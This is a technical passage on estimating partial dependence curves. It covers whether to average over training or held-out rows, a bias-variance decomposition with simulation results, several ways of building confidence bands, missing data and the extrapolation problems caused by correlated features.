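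Theory from causal inference helps separate harmless from harmful reuse of the training rows. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, studied treatment-effect estimates that rely on fitted prediction models. They proved that an analyst can reuse the training rows if the learner is stable, meaning that replacing one training row changes the predictions by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. An average of many models, each fitted to a small random subsample, can meet this condition.

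In their simulations, the prediction models were nearest-neighbour models, which copy the outcome of the most similar training case. With 50 cases, one control variable and models fitted to small subsamples, averaging over the rows used for fitting gave a bias of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.151, while splitting the data gave 0.022 and 0.173. When every model used the whole sample, each case was its own nearest neighbour, and the estimate was off by 0.5 in all 1,000 repetitions, whether there were 50 cases or 1,000. Splitting the data cut the bias to 0.017 or less.

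The memorising learner fails the stability condition too, since its prediction at a row changes completely when that row is replaced. The proof also assumes that models with similar predictions on real rows give similar averages. For partial dependence, this assumption is doubtful when features are strongly correlated, because the altered rows can be quite unlike real ones.

### Four sources of error

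Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimated curve into parts that an analyst can reason about separately. Let $D$ be the averaging sample, and write $\mathbb{E}_{D\mid\hat f}$ and $\mathrm{Var}_{D\mid\hat f}$ for the mean and variance over the samples that can occur together with a given model. At any value $x_S$, the expected squared error against the true curve is

$$\big(B_{\text{learner}} + B_{\text{est}}\big)^2 + V_{\text{learner}} + V_{\text{est}},$$

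where

$$
\begin{aligned}
B_{\text{learner}} &= \mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}\big] - \mathrm{PD}_f, &
B_{\text{est}} &= \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\mathbb{E}_{D\mid\hat f}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}\big] - \mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}\Big],\\
V_{\text{learner}} &= \mathrm{Var}_F\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D\mid\hat f}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}\big]\Big), &
V_{\text{est}} &= \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{D\mid\hat f}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}\big)\Big].
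\end{aligned}
$$

The derivation uses two standard facts. Expected squared error is squared bias plus variance, and total variance is the variance between models plus the average variance within one model. The two biases add before squaring, so they can partly cancel.

Learner bias $B_{\text{learner}}$ is the pointwise bias averaged over the complementary features. It depends on the learner and the number of training rows, but not on which rows are used for averaging. Estimation bias $B_{\text{est}}$ is zero for held-out rows from the same population, but no general formula is known for training rows. Estimation variance $V_{\text{est}}$ is the Monte Carlo variance, which falls as $1/n$ when the rows are independent.

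For held-out rows, learner variance $V_{\text{learner}}$ is the variance of the model's own curve from one training set to another. Heiß and colleagues bound it by the average pointwise variance of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{Var}_F\big[\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_F\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big]\Big].$$

This is because the curve's deviation is the mean, over all points, of the gap between one model's prediction and the learner's average prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the square of that mean is at most the mean of the squared gaps, with equality only if the gap is the same at almost every value of $X_C$. If a model is too high for some cases and too low for others, the errors partly cancel, and the curve varies less from model to model than the predictions it averages.

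The size of the saving varies along the curve. Suppose a linear regression on two features with correlation 0.9 is fitted to 100 cases, where the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1. At $x_1 = 0$ the curve has a variance of about 0.010 and the bound is 0.065. At $x_1 = 2$ the variance is 0.23 and the bound is 0.28. Far from the centre, nearly all of the curve's variance comes from error in the estimated coefficient on $X_1$. Every row shares that error, so averaging over rows does not reduce it.

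Holding out rows shrinks the averaging sample, which raises the estimation variance, and the training set, which usually raises the learner's variance and often its bias.

### The simulations

Heiß and colleagues measured these costs on three processes with known answers. One is the running function with two irrelevant features added, as before. Another is a test function of Friedman's with seven independent uniform features, two of them irrelevant:

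$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - \tfrac12)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 .$$

The third gives the amplitude of the sum of two interfering waves of the same frequency, which have amplitudes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and phases $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. It also has two irrelevant features. The outcome's standard deviation was five times that of the noise.

The researchers fitted a tuned and a deliberately overfitted version of both the generalised additive model from the previous section and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. They tuned over 200 trials on separate data, and picked the overfitting settings by hand so that the models did well on their training rows and poorly on new ones. They did this separately for each process and sample size.

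With 1,250 or 10,000 rows, they compared fitting and averaging on all the rows, fitting on 80% and averaging on the other 20%, and five-fold cross-validation. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data, computed each curve at 100 quantiles, centred it and dropped the two end points. The reference was the true function's partial dependence curve, averaged over 10,000 fresh rows.

The estimation variance was the spread of a fixed model's curves over fresh samples, and the learner variance was the rest of the total variance. When the curves are averaged over the training rows, any dependence between a model and the rows it was trained on therefore counts as learner variance.

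### Variance: cross-validation did best

The table gives the total variance of the XGBoost curves with 1,250 rows, averaged over the grid.

| Process and feature | Version | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running function, $X_1$ | overfitted | 0.0817 | 0.0857 | 0.0505 |
| Running function, $X_2$ | overfitted | 0.2263 | 0.2416 | 0.1291 |
| Friedman's function, $X_1$ | overfitted | 0.0862 | 0.1120 | 0.0460 |
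| Wave function, $X_1$ | overfitted | 0.0664 | 0.0855 | 0.0426 |
| Running function, $X_1$ | tuned | 0.0113 | 0.0123 | 0.0090 |
| Running function, $X_2$ | tuned | 0.0141 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |
| Friedman's function, $X_1$ | tuned | 0.0217 | 0.0280 | 0.0190 |
| Wave function, $X_1$ | tuned | 0.0270 | 0.0349 | 0.0230 |

Held-out rows were the worst choice in every line and cross-validation was the best. The differences were large for the overfitted models and modest for the tuned ones. Tuning mattered far more than the choice of rows. For $X_2$ in the running function, tuning cut the held-out variance from 0.24 to 0.016, while cross-validating the overfitted model only reduced the variance to 0.13.

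For Friedman's function, the curve for $X_1$ splits as follows:

| | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted: learner variance | 0.0833 | 0.0974 | 0.0432 |
| Overfitted: estimation variance | 0.0029 | 0.0146 | 0.0028 |
| Tuned: learner variance | 0.0209 | 0.0241 | 0.0182 |
| Tuned: estimation variance | 0.0008 | 0.0039 | 0.0008 |

Averaging over held-out rows instead of training rows raised the overfitted model's total variance by 0.026. Slightly less than half of the increase came from averaging over a fifth as many rows, and the rest came from fitting the model to 1,000 rows instead of 1,250. For the tuned model, the two changes contributed about equally to the increase.

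Cross-validation avoids the first drawback because every row is in the averaging sample once. The second remains, since each of its five models is also trained on only 1,000 rows. Averaging the models reduces the variance, by an amount that depends on how much they differ. If each has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their mean has variance $v(1 + 4\rho)/5$. Any two training sets share three quarters of their rows, so $\rho$ is well above zero. The figures for $X_2$ in the running function imply a correlation of about 0.4 for the overfitted trees and 0.6 for the tuned ones. Averaging reduced the variance of the overfitted trees from 0.24 to 0.13, whereas five uncorrelated models would have reduced it to 0.05.

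Molnar and colleagues propose the general form of this estimator. It refits the model on many resampled training sets, averages each model's predictions over the rows left out of its training set, and takes the mean of the resulting curves. More refits reduce the variance, but with a correlation of 0.4 it could not fall much below 0.10 in this example, because all the refits draw on the same data.

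A small averaging sample hurts the tuned additive model most. With 1,250 rows, the variance of its curve for $X_2$ in the running function was 0.0034 with training rows, 0.0086 with held-out rows and 0.0034 with cross-validation. The model fits the smooth running function so well that little learner variance is left to hide the Monte Carlo error. The true function, centred in the same way, has an estimation variance of about 0.0035 with 250 rows and 0.0007 with 1,250. This difference accounts for roughly half of the gap between held-out and training rows.

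In the same benchmark, the tuned trees had an estimation variance of only 0.0004 with 250 rows, about a ninth of the true function's. The variance of a centred curve comes from the interaction, so a value this low suggests that the trees learned much too little of $X_1X_2$ at the feature combinations over which partial dependence averages.

### Bias: negligible from training rows, with caveats

Averaging over training rows did not visibly add bias to the curves. For tuned XGBoost with 10,000 rows, the bias of the curve for $X_1$ in the running function was 0.414 with training rows, 0.420 with held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. For the tuned additive model it was 0.021, 0.023 and 0.023. Heiß and colleagues found no systematic pattern in bias across the three options, even for overfitted models, and conclude that averaging over training rows is empirically safe and often preferable.

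Their evidence is good enough to rule out a large effect in settings like these, but it is less sensitive to a small one than the figures suggest. The mean of 30 curves with a variance of 0.226 has a standard error of 0.087, so a bias of a few hundredths would be too small to detect for the overfitted trees. The options also differ in the number of training rows, so a small estimation bias from averaging over training rows could go unnoticed if the larger training set reduced the learner's bias by a similar amount. Centring also removes any error that is the same at every grid value, including the $1/n$ bias from the previous section, so the evidence is less reassuring about the curve's levels than about its shape.

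Heiß and colleagues list further limits of their study. They studied only two model classes and only processes with few features, they have no theory for the bias from training rows or for cross-validation, and they did not study averaging over data from a different population than the training data. High-dimensional data need the most caution because, with hundreds of features, almost any row can be recognised from its complementary features alone, which is what the memorising learner uses.

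The model's bias often limits accuracy more than the choice of rows does. With 1,250 rows, the held-out curve of overfitted XGBoost for $X_3$ in Friedman's function had a mean squared error of 0.640, of which 0.600 was squared bias. Cross-validation cut the variance from 0.042 to 0.017, a small reduction compared with the squared bias.

### Which rows to use

When the question is about one fixed model, as in an audit, cross-validation is unsuitable because it describes the models refitted in each fold instead of that one. The learner's bias and variance don't matter, because the target is this model's own curve. The auditor should average over rows that the model has not seen, drawn from the population it will be used on, and use enough of them to make the Monte Carlo error small. The rows don't need outcomes, so last month's loan applications are suitable even if nobody knows yet who will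 repay.

If unlabelled rows come from the same population as the labelled ones, an analyst can fit the model to all the labelled rows and average over the unlabelled ones. This avoids estimation bias without shrinking the training set.

With a small data set and no spare rows, a sensible default is to tune the learner, fit it to all the rows and average its predictions over those same rows. In the simulation with 1,250 rows, the tuned additive model's mean squared error for $X_1$ was 0.0051 with this approach and 0.0089 with held-out rows. Cross-validation gave 0.0053 and is safer if fitting the model five times is feasible. It needs no more predictions than averaging over the training rows.

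To check for memorising, the analyst can fit the model once more, to 80% of the rows, and draw its curve over those training rows and again over the held-out rows. For the memorising learner with 1,250 rows, the curves at $x_1 = 2$ would be about 1.4 over the training rows and 2.5 over the held-out rows, while chance alone would rarely separate them by more than 0.3. If the curves differ by more than their standard errors allow, the analyst should trust the held-out one and look for a feature that identifies individual rows. The documentation of an R package for effect plots on CRAN uses test data to draw the curves for an insurance model, and also mentions comparing or combining training and test results.

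With a large data set, the choice of rows to average over hardly affects accuracy, so the analyst may as well hold rows out to rule out estimation bias. At 10,000 rows, the variance of the tuned XGBoost curve for $X_2$ in the running function was 0.0043 with training rows, 0.0045 with 2,000 held-out rows and 0.0033 with cross-validation. The squared bias of the held-out curve was 0.118, more than twenty times any of these variances.

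If the model seems to overfit, for instance because its error is much higher on new rows than on training rows, the first remedy is to tune it again. When that isn't possible, cross-validation is the best of the three options, and it roughly halved the variance in the simulations. But the model that predicts best does not always have the most accurate curve. With 1,250 rows of the running function, tuning the overfitted trees lowered the mean squared error of the held-out curve for $X_2$ from 0.39 to 0.17, but raised it for $X_1$ from 0.19 to 0.30. Tuning improves accuracy on realistic rows, while the curve for $X_1$ also depends on predictions for rows that hardly ever occur.

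## Putting confidence bands around the curve

Heiß and colleagues could measure how much a curve varies between training sets because they generated new data for every repetition. An analyst with only one data set has to estimate that variation, and usually shows it with a confidence band. The band is an interval at each grid value, built to contain the target a stated share of the time, typically 95%. The target can be one model's own curve or the average curve that the learner would produce over many training sets. The band for the average curve is usually much wider.

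### A band for one fixed model

If the model is fixed, the only error in its estimated curve is Monte Carlo error, whose variance falls as $1/n$. Molnar and colleagues put this into a band:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S) \;\pm\; t_{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\hat f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big) - \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S)\Big)^2}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the average, and the multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The multiplier is about 1.96 for large samples and larger for small ones, because a standard error from a few rows is unreliable. The four rows from the hand calculation give an average of 3.75 at $x_1 = 2$, with a standard error of 1.64 and a multiplier of 3.18, so the band runs from $-1.5$ to 9.0. With 500 rows, the band would be about $\pm 0.19$ around the average.

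This is the right band for auditing one model, such as the one a lender currently uses, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to learn about the world. The linear regression from the running example has no Monte Carlo error, so its band has zero width even though its line is 0.9 too high.

A similar-looking plot shows the average curve plus and minus one standard deviation of the individual curves. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) points out that this range describes variation in the data, not uncertainty about the model. It doesn't narrow as rows are added, so it isn't a confidence band. In the running example, it is $\pm 2.1$ at $x_1 = 2$ for any sample size.

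### Refitting the learner

To include learner variance, the analyst has to see how the curve changes when the training data change. Molnar and colleagues refit the learner on resampled data:

1. Choose a grid and a number of refits $m$, such as 15.
2. Draw a training set from the $n$ rows. Either take a random 63.2% of them (subsampling), or draw $n$ rows with replacement (bootstrapping), which picks about 63.2% of the rows at least once.
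3. Fit the learner to the training set.
4. Compute the model's partial dependence curve over the rows left out of the training set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $m$ curves.
6. At each grid value, calculate the mean of the $m$ curves and their sample variance, $s^2(x_S)$.

The mean is the estimated curve, and the band around it is

$$\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(x_S) \;\pm\; t_{m-1}\sqrt{\Big(\frac1m + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\,s^2(x_S)},$$

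where $n_1$ is the number of training rows and $n_2$ the number of left-out rows. Both the model and the averaging sample change from one refit to the next, so the spread of the curves reflects learner variance and Monte Carlo error together.

The term $n_2/n_1$ is needed because the refits all draw on the same $n$ rows. Any peculiarity of those rows affects all the curves alike, so it doesn't show up in the differences between them. If every refit used completely new data, the variance of the mean would be $s^2/m$.

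Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, give the algebra. Suppose that each curve has variance $v$ at some grid value and that any two curves have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = v(1-\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\overline{\mathrm{PD}}\big) = v\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big) = \Big(\frac1m + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

The simple estimate $s^2/m$ leaves out the term with $\rho$, which doesn't shrink however many times the analyst refits.

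The correlation is hard to estimate from one data set, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with a guess. In their study of prediction error, they assumed that a model's loss on a row depends on the row and the size of the training set, but not on which rows the training set contains. The correlation is then $n_2/n$, the average share of one refit's left-out rows that another refit also leaves out, and $\rho/(1-\rho)$ becomes $n_2/n_1$. With 15 refits on 63.2% subsamples, the factor in front of $s^2$ rises from $1/15 = 0.067$ to $0.067 + 0.58 = 0.65$, which makes the band $\sqrt{0.65/0.067} \approx 3.1$ times as wide.

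For partial dependence, the guess is right for the Monte Carlo error, which depends only on the left-out rows, but it tends to be too low for learner variance. The coefficients of a linear regression behave roughly like averages over the training rows, and two 63.2% subsamples share 63.2% of their rows, so the correlation between the curves is closer to 0.63 than to the guessed 0.37. The factor should then be about 1.8 instead of 0.65. With 0.65, a corrected band meant to cover its target 95% of the time would cover it only about 78% of the time.

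### How often the bands cover their target

Molnar and colleagues measured coverage on two processes with features spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and noise of variance 1. The mean outcome was $x_1 - x_2$ in one and $x_1 - \sqrt{1-x_2} + x_3x_4 + (x_4/10)^2$ in the other. They fitted linear regressions, single regression trees and random forests to 100 or 1,000 rows, with 15 refits each, and repeated every experiment 10,000 times. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% bands with 1,000 rows, averaged over the features and five grid values.

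| Process and learner | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear process, linear regression | 41% | 89% | 33% | 80% |
| Linear process, random forest | 38% | 87% | 35% | 83% |
| Linear process, tree | 57% | 96% | 48% | 91% |
| Non-linear process, linear regression | 41% | 89% | 33% | 81% |
| Non-linear process, random forest | 38% | 86% | 36% | 83% |
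| Non-linear process, tree | 59% | 97% | 51% | 94% |

Across both sample sizes, uncorrected bands covered their target 33% to 59% of the time and corrected bands 80% to 98%. Coverage was 95% throughout when each refit used new data, so the shortfall comes from reusing rows across refits. Coverage for linear regression was about as low as the correlation of 0.63 predicts. It was higher for single trees, probably because small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree, which lowers the correlation between refits.

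The study measured coverage of the learner's expected curve, estimated from 10,000 separate runs, rather than of the true partial dependence curve. Linear regression therefore has coverage as good on the non-linear process as on the linear one, even though a straight line cannot follow $-\sqrt{1-x_2}$.

Bootstrap bands were wider than subsampling bands, and their coverage was usually closer to 95%. A bootstrap training set contains some rows several times, which makes the curves differ more from one another. If the learner tunes itself by splitting its training data, copies of one row can end up on both sides of the split, a problem that subsampling avoids.

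More refits don't help much. The half-width of the corrected band is about $1.87s$ with 10 refits, $1.73s$ with 15 and $1.60s$ with 30. Molnar and colleagues found that coverage worsened as the number of refits rose from 2 to 30, and they recommend about 15. Nadeau and Bengio also saw little gain beyond 15 in their tests of prediction error. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, recommends the same number with the same correction and reports that coverage improves but is still imperfect.

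Safer estimates of the variance take more computation. Nadeau and Bengio also propose splitting the data at random into two halves and running the whole procedure on each. The halves have no rows in common, so half the squared difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a data set of half the size. Smaller data sets usually give more variable results, so this estimate tends to be too high for the full data set, which makes the bands too wide. With 10 such splits and 15 refits per half, a curve would need 300 extra model fits. Molnar and colleagues mention a repeated nested cross-validation that could take up to 1,000 times as much computation as their correction, and they consider estimating this variance properly an open problem.

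A researcher wondered whether a bump in the forest's curve for age in the heart disease data was real, so they refitted the forest 15 times. The new band was wider than the fixed-model band and the bump was smoother, so part of the bump came from the original forest. Risk still rose with age.

### Taking the spread of bootstrap curves directly

Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, use the standard bootstrap. They draw a bootstrap sample, refit the model, compute the curve over that same sample, and repeat. The standard deviation of the curves is the standard error. In the notation above, this multiplies $s^2$ by 1 instead of 0.65, so the band is about 24% wider relative to the spread of the curves. A factor of 1 is about right for a learner that behaves like an average over its training rows. But a standard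 deviation from 15 curves is rough, and analysts who use the bootstrap this way usually run hundreds of refits.

Cook and colleagues mostly look at the slope of the curve, which for a linear regression equals the coefficient. On 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa, their bootstrap standard errors for nine coefficients differed from the usual regression ones by 2% to 12%. That is a good check for linear regression, but it provides little evidence about the support vector machine, neural network, boosted trees and random forest they fitted to the same data, which have no standard formula to compare against. Their random forest explained 98% of the variance in its training data and 84% in cross-validation, so averaging over its training rows calls for some caution.

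Bootstrapping the slope itself is worthwhile because errors at neighbouring grid values mostly cancel in a slope, so the slope can be well determined even when the band for the curve's height is wide. The support vector machine's slope for lot area was positive for small lots and statistically indistinguishable from zero beyond 15,000 square feet. For tree models, the slope is zero between jumps, so Cook and colleagues recommend plotting the height instead.

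### Bands from the model's own uncertainty

Some models supply a measure of their own uncertainty, which saves refitting. A Gaussian process, for instance, treats the unknown function as random and returns a mean prediction for every point and a covariance for every pair of points. Moosbauer and colleagues use these to get the variance of the curve. If $\hat K(x_S)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between the predictions for the altered rows, then

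$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(x_S)\big] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \hat K(x_S)_{ij}.$$

This holds only if the covariances are right, which depends on the analyst's choice of kernel, the function that determines how similar the outcomes at two points should be. They therefore also offer a simpler version, the average of the $n$ variances on the diagonal. This average is never smaller than the exact formula's result, and they found it less sensitive to a badly chosen kernel.

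Molnar and colleagues compared these bands with bands from refitting. The outcome was $4X_1 - 2X_2 + 2X_3 - X_4 + X_5$ plus noise, with independent uniform features. This time the target was the true curve, which they calculated exactly. They fitted each model to 63.2% of the rows and averaged over the rest. They built the refitting bands from 15 subsamples and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

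| Model and rows | Coverage, model-based | Coverage, refitting | Mean width, model-based | Mean width, refitting | Monte Carlo standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, 200 | 66% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian process, 1,000 | 71% | 97% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Linear regression, 200 | 34% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Linear regression, 1,000 | 35% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

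The model-based formula treats the averaging sample as fixed, so it omits Monte Carlo error. The outcomes had little noise, and the linear regression learned its coefficients accurately, but with 200 rows in total, it averaged over only about 74 rows. The Monte Carlo standard error alone was as large as the full width of the band. The omitted error can't be the whole explanation for the Gaussian process with 1,000 rows, because its bands were wider on average than the refitting bands. The widths of the Gaussian process bands had a standard deviation of 0.31, larger than their mean, so many of these bands must have been far too narrow.

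The model-based bands failed here because most of the variation came from the rows used for averaging. The refitting bands did much better than in the first study because Nadeau and Bengio's correction is accurate for that source of variation.

Omitting Monte Carlo error did no harm in the application Moosbauer and colleagues designed their band for. They were studying how a learner's settings affect its error by averaging over settings drawn uniformly from a range the analyst chooses, and a computer can generate as many of these as needed. With ordinary data, the analyst can add the Monte Carlo variance from the fixed-model band to the model-based variance, provided the rows used for averaging were not used for fitting. In the linear regression with 200 rows, this gives a band about 0.6 wide, which is safe but wider than the band from refitting, because refitting eventually averages over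 all 200 rows.

#### Bayesian tree models

A Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) model is a sum of many trees, with a prior that keeps each tree small. The fitting algorithm produces many such sums, each a random draw from the models that are plausible given the prior and the data. *BART* (2008) describes computing the partial dependence curve for every draw and taking the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the curves at each grid value. *bartMachine* (2013) introduces an R package that plots such intervals.

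Bayesians call this a credible interval. Given the model and the prior, the curve lies inside it with 95% probability. The formula averages every draw over the same $n$ rows, so it also leaves out Monte Carlo error.

The interval also depends on the model's assumptions about noise. *BARTSIMP* (2023) extends BART to spatial data, where nearby observations resemble each other. With 1,000 draws from each model, BARTSIMP and plain BART gave similar curves for six variables, but plain BART's intervals were much narrower, which the paper attributes to BART underestimating uncertainty for such data. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (Zhu and Rastelli, 2026) applies BART to data from 30 Chinese provinces between 2000 and 2022 and finds an inverted U-shaped relationship between green finance and the carbon intensity of the economy. Its credible bands may also be too narrow, because the model treats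 the noise as independent, although successive years in one province are probably alike. Refitting on randomly chosen rows has the same weakness, so with such data it is better to resample whole provinces.

#### Bands across competing models

A *Rashomon set* is a collection of models that predict almost equally well. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the partial dependence curves of the models in such a set and builds a band by resampling those models. The band shows how much the average curve depends on which good models are in the set. It narrows as the analyst adds models, even if the number of rows stays the same, so it isn't a substitute for resampling the data.

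### When some of the data are missing

Analysts often impute (fill in) missing feature values before fitting a model. If they fill each gap once and treat the guesses as real data, the band doesn't include the uncertainty in those guesses.

Multiple imputation fills the gaps $M$ times with different plausible values. The analyst runs the refitting procedure on each completed data set and combines the results with a formula known as Rubin's rules. If $W$ is the average of the $M$ variance estimates and $B$ is the variance of the $M$ curves around their mean, the total variance is

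$$W + \Big(1 + \frac1M\Big)B.$$

Filling in the gaps once gives no estimate of $B$.

Golchian and Wright tested how much this matters, using versions of the two processes of Molnar and colleagues with correlated, normally distributed features. They generated 1,000 rows, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and filled the gaps in four ways. Two methods filled each gap once, using the feature's mean or a random forest (MissForest). The other two were variants of multiple imputation by chained equations, which predicts each incomplete feature from the rest. These produced 10, 20 or 40 completed data sets, depending on how much was missing. Golchian and Wright then fitted linear regressions and small boosted tree models with up to 20 refits per data set, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The target was the learner's expected curve with complete data.

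For boosted trees with 40% of the values missing, the bands from single imputation covered the target too rarely, and MissForest did slightly worse than mean imputation. Multiple imputation that filled gaps with observed values from similar rows did well on both processes. The curves had very little bias with any method, so single imputation failed because its bands were too narrow. For linear regression, all the methods did considerably worse when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself, as it does when people with high incomes decline to report them.

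Prediction error is a poor way to detect this problem. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values from a data set of 1,599 red wines and predicted the wines' quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation, yet mean imputation made alcohol, the most important feature, look much less important than it was. Multiple imputation takes a lot of computation, however, because 40 completed data sets with 15 refits each require 600 models.

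### A band for the whole curve

All the bands so far are pointwise, so the 95% applies to each grid value separately. The chance that a band contains the whole target curve is lower. With 20 grid values and independent errors, it would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In practice the errors at neighbouring values are similar, so the chance doesn't fall as far. In the running example, if we average the true function over a large sample and draw a pointwise 95% band from $x_1 = -2$ to 2, the band contains the whole true curve about 86% of the time.

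A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) defines it this way for survival curves. Instead of 1.96, the band's multiplier is the 95th percentile of the largest standardised error anywhere on the grid. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) finds this percentile for treatment effects in separate subgroups by drawing one independent normal number per subgroup and recording the largest in absolute value. For 20 subgroups the multiplier is 3.02.

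That would be wider than necessary for a partial dependence curve, whose errors are correlated along the grid. For a fixed model, random weights preserve the correlation. Give each row $i$ a weight $G_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compute

$$Z(x_S) = \frac{\sum_i G_i\big(\hat f(x_S, x_C^{(i)}) - \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\hat f(x_S, x_C^{(i)}) - \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big)^2}}$$

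at every grid value. Record the largest $|Z|$, repeat with new weights a few thousand times, and take the 95th percentile. This requires no further predictions. In the running example the multiplier comes out at about 2.44, which widens the band by a quarter. *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment* (2026) uses the same kind of weights for a band around a dose-response curve.

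Fifteen refits are too few to estimate the 95th percentile of a maximum. A cruder option is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the grid values. With 20 values and 15 refits, this raises the multiplier from 2.14 to about 3.7.

A pointwise band is enough if the analyst chose one feature value in advance. A simultaneous band is necessary for questions about the whole range, such as whether the curve is flat or has a bump anywhere.

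### Why none of these bands covers learner bias

For the learner that shrinks every prediction by 20%, the expected curve at $x_1 = 2$ is 2.0 instead of 2.5. Every refit shrinks in the same way, so the spread of the curves contains no trace of the missing 0.5. Even a band with exactly 95% coverage of 2.0 can do badly for the true value:

| Standard error of the curve at $x_1 = 2$ | Coverage of the learner's expected curve (2.0) | Coverage of the true curve (2.5) |
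|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% |

If the learner's bias stays the same, more data make the band less likely to cover the true curve, because the band tightens around the wrong value. Simultaneous bands and multiple imputation don't solve this problem, since they also measure variation around the learner's expected curve. A model-based band has the same problem if the model's assumptions are wrong.

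The bias can exceed the width of the band. For the tuned boosted trees of Heiß and colleagues, a band of two standard deviations would extend only about 0.13 on either side of the curve, while the bias was 0.42. To get a band valid for the true curve, the analyst has to correct the estimate for the learner's bias before measuring its spread.

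## How extrapolation undermines the curve

The bias that a confidence band leaves out is often largest where the model had few or no training cases. A model extrapolates when it predicts for feature combinations that are rare or absent in its training data. Partial dependence routinely requires extrapolation when features depend on one another, because it changes one feature and keeps the others fixed.

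### Rows that match no real case

To compute the curve at a height of two metres, the calculation replaces a newborn's height of 52 cm with two metres but keeps the weight of 4 kg. The prediction for the resulting person counts as much in the average as the prediction for a real basketball player.

Categorical features produce equally strange rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where judging the importance of pregnancy means predicting for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

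In the running example, no combination is strictly impossible, but many are implausible. Among real cases with $X_1 = 2$, $X_2$ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so about 95% of them have an $X_2$ between 0.93 and 2.67. The partial dependence average instead uses $X_2$ values from a standard normal distribution, only 17% of which fall in that range. The table gives this share for other correlations and other points on the curve.

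| Correlation | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 88% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 45% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 14% | 3% |

The problem is worst at the ends of the curve, but it also affects the middle. With a correlation of 0.9, more than a third of the rows are outside the range even at $x_1 = 0$, the centre of the data.

More data barely helps. Out of 10,000 training cases, about 108 have $X_1$ between 1.9 and 2.1, and the expected number of those with a negative $X_2$ is 0.002. Yet half the rows averaged at $x_1 = 2$ have a negative $X_2$.

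Gaps in the data, like correlation, can cause extrapolation. Kronseder, in *PDP and Correlated Features*, simulated two independent features and deleted every case in which both lay between 0 and 1.5. The partial dependence curves of a random forest and a support vector machine then departed visibly from the true effects, especially for the feature with a non-linear effect. When the features were also strongly correlated, both models' curves were far from the true effects.

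### Where the true curve has no value

The true regression function $f$ has no value at a point where no case can exist, because there are no outcomes to average. Formally, $f$ is defined only up to changes on a set of points with probability zero, so two functions that differ only at impossible points are equally valid versions of $f$. They give the same mean outcome for every group of real cases, but their partial dependence curves can differ.

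Suppose the running process could never produce a case whose $X_2$ is more than 1 away from $0.9X_1$. At $x_1 = 2$ the possible values of $X_2$ run from 0.8 to 2.8, and about 79% of the rows in the average lie outside this range. Setting $f$ to 10 instead of 0 at the impossible points raises the curve at $x_1 = 2$ by 7.9. Neither choice is wrong, so the partial dependence at $x_1 = 2$ has no single true value.

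The theorem about unbiased learners does not apply at impossible points either. A learner returns a number for any row, so its average prediction exists even at an impossible point. But there is no $f(x)$ to compare it with, so the learner's bias is undefined.

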